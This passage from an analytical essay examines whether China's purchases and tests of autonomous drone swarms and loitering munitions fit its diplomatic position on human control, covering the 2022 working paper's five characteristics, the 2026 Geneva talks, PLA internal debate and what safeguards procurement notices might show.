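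China has made visible progress since then, at least on the civilian side. In November 2026, a Chinese team set a world record with a swarm of 116 underwater drones. Hively (2026), in *A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm world record*, sees the record as a sign of geopolitical confidence, not just a gimmick. Coordinating that many drones is impressive because they can barely communicate underwater, but the record has no known link to the PLA.

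There is less evidence on surface boats. Norinco presented the Sharp Shark-10 in early 2026 as a concept, the stage before a working prototype. Like an aircraft, a surface boat can communicate by radio and satellite, so it has less need to attack on its own unless someone jams those links.

### From the test range to the battlefield

Almost everything known about these tests comes from state television or the manufacturers, who have good reason to exaggerate. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, warned that the sophistication of weapons advertised as autonomous was difficult to evaluate. CCTV's Atlas report ends with an animation of a swarm, which can easily lead viewers to think the test included more than it did.

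State media do sometimes report failures. Janes describes an exercise in which an army brigade fired anti-aircraft guns at a practice swarm and, according to CCTV, destroyed only 40 percent of it.

*Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) summarizes an assessment published in September 2026 by CETC's own research institute. The institute complains of duplicated projects and hype, and points out that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat. It claims that China has mastered formation flying, route planning and the division of tasks in swarms of identical fixed-wing drones. It concedes that swarms still struggle to find small targets in cluttered surroundings and to adapt their tactics to an opponent. Mixed swarms of aircraft, ground vehicles and boats remain a goal.

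CETC wants more government backing for its field, so it has some interest in stressing the work that remains. But manufacturers rarely admit to weaknesses they don't have, and the list fits the demonstrations well. The Atlas film, for example, showed a few large targets on a range and no opposing force.

CETC also lists jamming among its research priorities, which is hard to reconcile with its engineers' descriptions of drones that need no signal. *Development Status and Key Technology Analysis of Loitering Munition* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), written by engineers at another CETC institute, also lists jam-resistant communication and swarm coordination among the main technical bottlenecks. DroneXL's *China drone swarm hunts through jamming* (2026) dismisses the 100 percent figure reported for one Chinese result as noise, but takes the direction of the research seriously. Jamming has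 long been the cheap and reliable defence against drones. Software that lets a swarm continue without a radio link would weaken that defence, so the PLA has a practical reason to want autonomy whatever its view of human control.

Another obstacle is the shortage of training data, which Fedasiuk and colleagues partly blame on the PLA's lack of combat experience. China studies the war in Ukraine more systematically than any other outside power, according to The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026), but not fighting in the war limits what it can learn. Footage of Russian and Ukrainian vehicles would also be of limited use for training a drone to recognize an American destroyer.

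The PLA can do more about training. Morris and colleagues report that its annual training requirements now include drone warfare, which it used to practise only in occasional exercises. In January 2026, CCTV showed a navy unit practising against several waves of attack drones that flew just above the water. But Fedasiuk and colleagues describe long-standing problems with training, including a rigid organizational culture and friction between the services. Bresnick, in *China bets big on military AI*, doubts that the PLA has enough technically skilled people. Even a swarm that needs only one airborne operator requires ground crews to load it, repair it and update its software when the enemy changes its radars.

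## Do the purchases fit what China says about human control?

The purchases mostly fit what China says, but mainly because China proposes to ban so little. Its formal proposal covers only an extreme kind of weapon, and nothing in the public records resembles it. What the PLA buys and tests is harder to reconcile with China's broader promises about human control and restraint.

### What China would ban

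Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons causing excessive or indiscriminate harm. The key document, China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which each country would regulate in its own way.

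China defines unacceptable autonomous weapons by five characteristics. They have enough explosive or other means to kill. No human intervenes or has control "during the entire process of executing a task". Nobody can stop them once they have started. They kill regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. They also learn from their surroundings, expanding their abilities beyond what people expected.

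Suppose an army sends 20 armed drones to hunt air-defence vehicles in an area ten kilometres across. The drones choose their own targets and attack without needing approval, but an operator watches them and can call them back. Their software doesn't change after take-off. The table compares this swarm with a radar-hunting loitering munition like the ASN-301, assuming the munition has no data link.

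| Characteristic | Swarm with recall | Radar-hunting munition without a data link |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the whole task | Probably not, since an operator supervises | Arguably yes, once it is in the air |
| Impossible to stop | No | Yes |
| Kills regardless of target | No | No, it looks for certain radar signals |
| Learns beyond expectations | No | No |

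The swarm has one of the five characteristics, or two if a supervisor who never steps in doesn't count as control. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the ban covers neither the swarm nor the munition, even though the swarm selects and attacks targets by itself. A designer could avoid the ban just by adding a stop command. China would also give up very little, because a weapon that kills regardless of target is of no use to an army that has its own soldiers nearby.

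China's paper invites states to prohibit weapons "with all of the five characteristics", but it introduces the list with the words "include but not limited to". The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five to be banned, and Gerald Mako reads it that way in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. On that reading, any further characteristic would make the ban even narrower. But China never states that a weapon with only four of the five is acceptable.

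Acceptable weapons have to meet a separate standard. They may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend them "at any time", and they must distinguish soldiers from civilians. The swarm could meet this standard while its radio link works. If the enemy jams the link and the drones keep attacking, nobody can suspend them, so they no longer meet it. The munition never meets it, because it has no data link through which anyone could suspend it. Both weapons would then be neither acceptable nor unacceptable, and China doesn't explain what should happen to such weapons. It might answer that the munition is merely "automatic", since in its paper it asks states to distinguish automatic weapons from autonomous ones, and weapons aimed at equipment from those aimed at people.

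The paper is also inconsistent about the software the PLA buys most openly. In one paragraph, China treats reconnaissance drones as outside the "killing chain", so their autonomy raises no humanitarian concern. Two paragraphs later, it lists observation as the first link. A drone that finds a ship for a missile crew could therefore count as inside or outside the chain. This hardly affects whether target-recognition contracts fit China's position, because China opposes general restrictions on autonomy at individual links.

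### From a ban on use to "human primacy"

China has used the five characteristics since at least April 2018, according to *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018). That month, its delegation called for a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons but stressed that the ban should cover only their use. On the same day, the Chinese air force published details of a competition for fully autonomous drone swarms. The two announcements are compatible because a ban on use would still allow an army to develop, buy and store such weapons.

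The 2022 paper goes somewhat further and proposes banning the weapons themselves, on the model of the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which bans lasers designed to blind people permanently but not other military lasers. It also asks countries for more self-restraint in research and development. Ambassador Li Song made a similar appeal at a UN conference in December 2021, saying that great powers especially should show restraint in developing AI weapons, according to the South China Morning Post.

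China repeated the call for restraint at the UN General Assembly in October 2025 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025). The delegation supported a legally binding agreement "when the conditions are mature", and wanted states to agree first on what the weapons are and which to regulate. In a working paper the next month, China (2025) called for a balance between "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns". Mako reports in the Lieber Institute article that China kept the five-part threshold throughout 2025. That November, 156 states backed a resolution urging action towards a binding agreement. China abstained, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

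The defence ministry's statement of 11 March 2026 sounds much stricter. Jiang Bin, the ministry's spokesperson, was answering a reporter's question about the American military's demand for unrestricted use of AI and its use of AI tools against Venezuela and Iran, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Jiang warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies. In the English version, Jiang said that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control" and warned of "technological runaway" and a future like that in the film *The Terminator*.

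*人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* (roughly, "Military AI should stay human-led and not run out of control"), from China's Ministry of National Defense, includes both language versions of the statement. The Chinese answer says that people should lead in military uses of AI, but it lacks the other version's clause about putting all relevant weapons under human control. The translator may just have been spelling out a familiar position, since China had written much the same about acceptable weapons in 2022. Still, the statement's firmest promise appears only in the version for foreigners. Neither version explains what control requires, so the term could cover both a person who approves each shot and a person who watches 96 drones.

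### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating. According to a United Nations transcript, their expert group had adopted a report by consensus on 4 September, containing elements of a possible agreement "without prejudging its nature". The conference ended on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), states have until 2028 to do so but have not committed to binding rules.

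*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft grew weaker during the last night. At about two in the morning, it still called on states to "negotiate" an agreement that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold blames Russia and the United States and does not mention China.

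Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting, places China among the states that said they supported or were open to a new protocol. Britain, France, Germany and Japan preferred a nonbinding agreement. American officials said that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week.

China was therefore more favourable to a treaty than several American allies, at least in public. This carried little risk, because any single state can block a decision under the convention and Russia was already doing so. China can also still reject a later draft that defines the weapons more broadly than it likes. Its position will be better tested when the drafters have to decide whether to prohibit swarms like the one above.

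### The debate inside the PLA

Some PLA officers seem troubled by autonomous weapons. In 2021, three PLA researchers responded to reports that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked a person in Libya without human direction. They wrote that fully autonomous weapons lacked moral responsibility and seriously challenged humanitarian law and international peace. Fedasiuk and colleagues, who quote them, say similar concerns are common in PLA research papers and opinion pieces. However, a Chinese officer risks nothing by criticizing a Turkish weapon, and the criticism matches the official line.

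Other worries are practical. A 2020 CSET study found Chinese officers and defence engineers concerned that AI could weaken China's air defences, expose its command systems to attack, or leave the PLA less time to respond to an attack. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* examines the obstacles that Chinese defence experts see to military AI, and a GMF podcast, *Chinese Perspectives on Military Uses of AI*, presents this research as evidence of those obstacles. The officers and experts are probably sincere, because they want the weapons to work. But they aren't objecting to autonomy itself, and their concerns would fade as the technology improved.

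Liu Peng, a professor at the PLA University of Science and Technology, is among the more optimistic. Liu wrote in 2020 that most intelligent systems for combat decisions were semi-autonomous, with humans in the loop, and that the PLA should "introduce learning into the combat decision-making process". The stated purpose was "mutual error correction", which presumably means that people and software would check each other. This would give machines a larger role while keeping people involved. According to Fedasiuk and colleagues, others in the PLA go further and expect war to become too fast for people to respond to an imminent attack without fully automated systems.

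A recent series in PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, also focuses on speed. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports at least four articles since 30 July 2026 on giving frontline commanders more freedom. In October, two writers complained that troops in recent wars had missed opportunities because they had to seek approval "level by level". They proposed that a unit's authority widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again afterwards. On 2 November, two researchers at the Air Force Research Institute described how Ukrainian units using the Delta battlefield system can strike without asking again if the target is in their assigned area and a superior has already delegated the authority.

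These articles are only about human officers. Officers who can decide faster might even reduce the pressure to automate, since much of the delay comes from waiting for headquarters. But the air force researchers describe officers acting within an assigned area and with permission given in advance. Loitering munitions operate under almost the same rule, so an army that accepts it for junior officers will find it easier to accept for drones.

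Xi has consistently pushed for more of the technology. He told the PLA in 2017 to speed up intelligentization, and in July 2026 he called for more uncrewed and intelligent systems. OECD's *China Accelerates AI Integration in Military Modernization*, an AI-generated summary of news reports, gives 2027 as the target for an intelligent military system, which does not fit easily with the gradual process Xinhua described. Neither account describes Xi ordering weapons that attack without human approval. But it is hard to see how the restraint China asks of great powers has affected its own programme.

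### Why the words and the purchases might differ

The PLA's own vocabulary gives some support to the suspicion that China's diplomacy is a cover for developing autonomous weapons. Kania found that a PLA dictionary from 2011 defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. That definition covers much of what China's diplomats exclude from theirs. The PLA also has a concept of "legal warfare", which means using law to constrain or discredit an opponent. Kania suggests that China's support for a ban may be meant to pressure the United States and other democracies, whose governments are more sensitive to public opinion. But China hides little of its development, which weakens this explanation. State television broadcast the Atlas swarm's "autonomous strike" with evident pride.

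China may instead be sincere about human control but require less of it than its critics want. Its 2022 standard permits a high degree of autonomy as long as people can suspend the weapon, which amounts to a human on the loop. Kania observed in 2018 that the PLA seemed fairly comfortable with that arrangement. The purchases also fit this explanation, including the few command contracts from 2020 that CSET could assess. Those contracts seemed meant to support human decisions, and one was for a system to help a ship's officers keep operating with fewer people after casualties. Companies that claim the PLA as a client advertise software for assigning weapons to targets, but Fedasiuk and colleagues could not confirm from the records that the PLA had bought it.

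Unlike most explanations of China's motives, this one can be tested. Fielding an armed swarm that kept choosing targets after losing contact with its operator would violate China's own standard for acceptable weapons. CETC's engineers claim that Atlas needs no signal, which may describe such a swarm, but the claim is too vague to tell.

The Communist Party's wish to control its officers may also limit what they hand over to machines. Every PLA unit has a Party committee that oversees major decisions, and its commander shares responsibility with a political commissar. Kania argues that a military so reluctant to trust people with discretion is unlikely to trust software with it, and recalls a Chinese chatbot that went offline after answering "No" when someone asked whether it loved the Communist Party. This motive is more reassuring than a diplomatic promise, because the Party would be protecting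 itself. DroneXL reports that American analysts doubt the Party will let officers decide for themselves, and even the PLA Daily writers want strategic and campaign-level operations kept under central command.

But distrust of officers could also favour machines. Software follows rules that headquarters wrote, has no political ambitions, and behaves the same in every copy. A leader who fears that a captain will hesitate or disobey might prefer a drone with a fixed target list. The Party's habits therefore seem to give more reason to expect tight rules on when a swarm may launch than a requirement that a person approve each attack.

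Finally, China may be hedging, much as the United States does. Neither country wants to give up a potentially decisive weapon while the other might build it, and Fedasiuk and colleagues describe a security dilemma driven by mistrust and fast-moving technology. They also find similar disagreements within both militaries, and American defence officials have made the same argument about speed. Mako writes in a Lieber Institute article that China, like other major powers, discloses little about how it reviews new weapons for legality. Much of what looks suspicious in the Chinese records would look ordinary in American ones. But almost any purchase is consistent with hedging, so the records are weak evidence for it.

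A government can sincerely want supervision and still keep its options open. Those two motives would explain the narrow definition, the conditional support for a treaty and the steady purchases of components. This explanation seems simpler than a secret plan, but the public record cannot rule one out because it would look much the same in either case.

### What concern would look like in a purchase notice

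If the PLA takes human control seriously, its technical requirements should contain some evidence of it. A procurement notice might require a drone to hold fire until an operator confirms the target. It might also require a separate, jam-resistant link for aborting an attack, or a drone that returns or crashes harmlessly if it receives no signal for 30 seconds.

Reliability testing would be visible too, because it is expensive. Suppose the PLA wanted to be 95 percent confident that its software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target less than once in 1,000 sightings. If the true error rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in 3,000 independent sightings would be:

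0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The testers would therefore need about 3,000 sightings without a mistake, and they would have to repeat much of the work for snow, smoke and camouflage. This would require test ranges, vehicles and months of flying, and would be hard to finish in the three to six months that many of the 2023 and 2024 requests allow.

No published study of the notices seems to have looked for such requirements systematically. *Harnessed Lightning* included "human-machine" among its search terms but no terms for confirmation, abort, safety or testing, and none of its seven areas of use covered safeguards. Probasco and colleagues also give no figure for such requirements in the later requests.

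The 2020 records include some contracts for testing. Fedasiuk and colleagues list one from a munitions test base for research on how to test a jamming drone, and another from the Academy of Military Sciences for a platform that checks software code automatically. These contracts show that the PLA pays to find out whether its equipment works, but not whether it tests for attacks on the wrong target. Every army has reasons unrelated to humanitarian law to want reliable weapons. It has such reasons to want an abort link too, since the link also saves expensive drones and protects the army's own troops.

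Anyone who runs this search will need to read more than the contract titles. One of the 2020 contracts was for the "autonomous and controllable transformation" of a software management system at a space launch centre. The phrase is probably a translation of a stock Chinese expression for technology that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers, although in English it sounds like a safeguard for human control.
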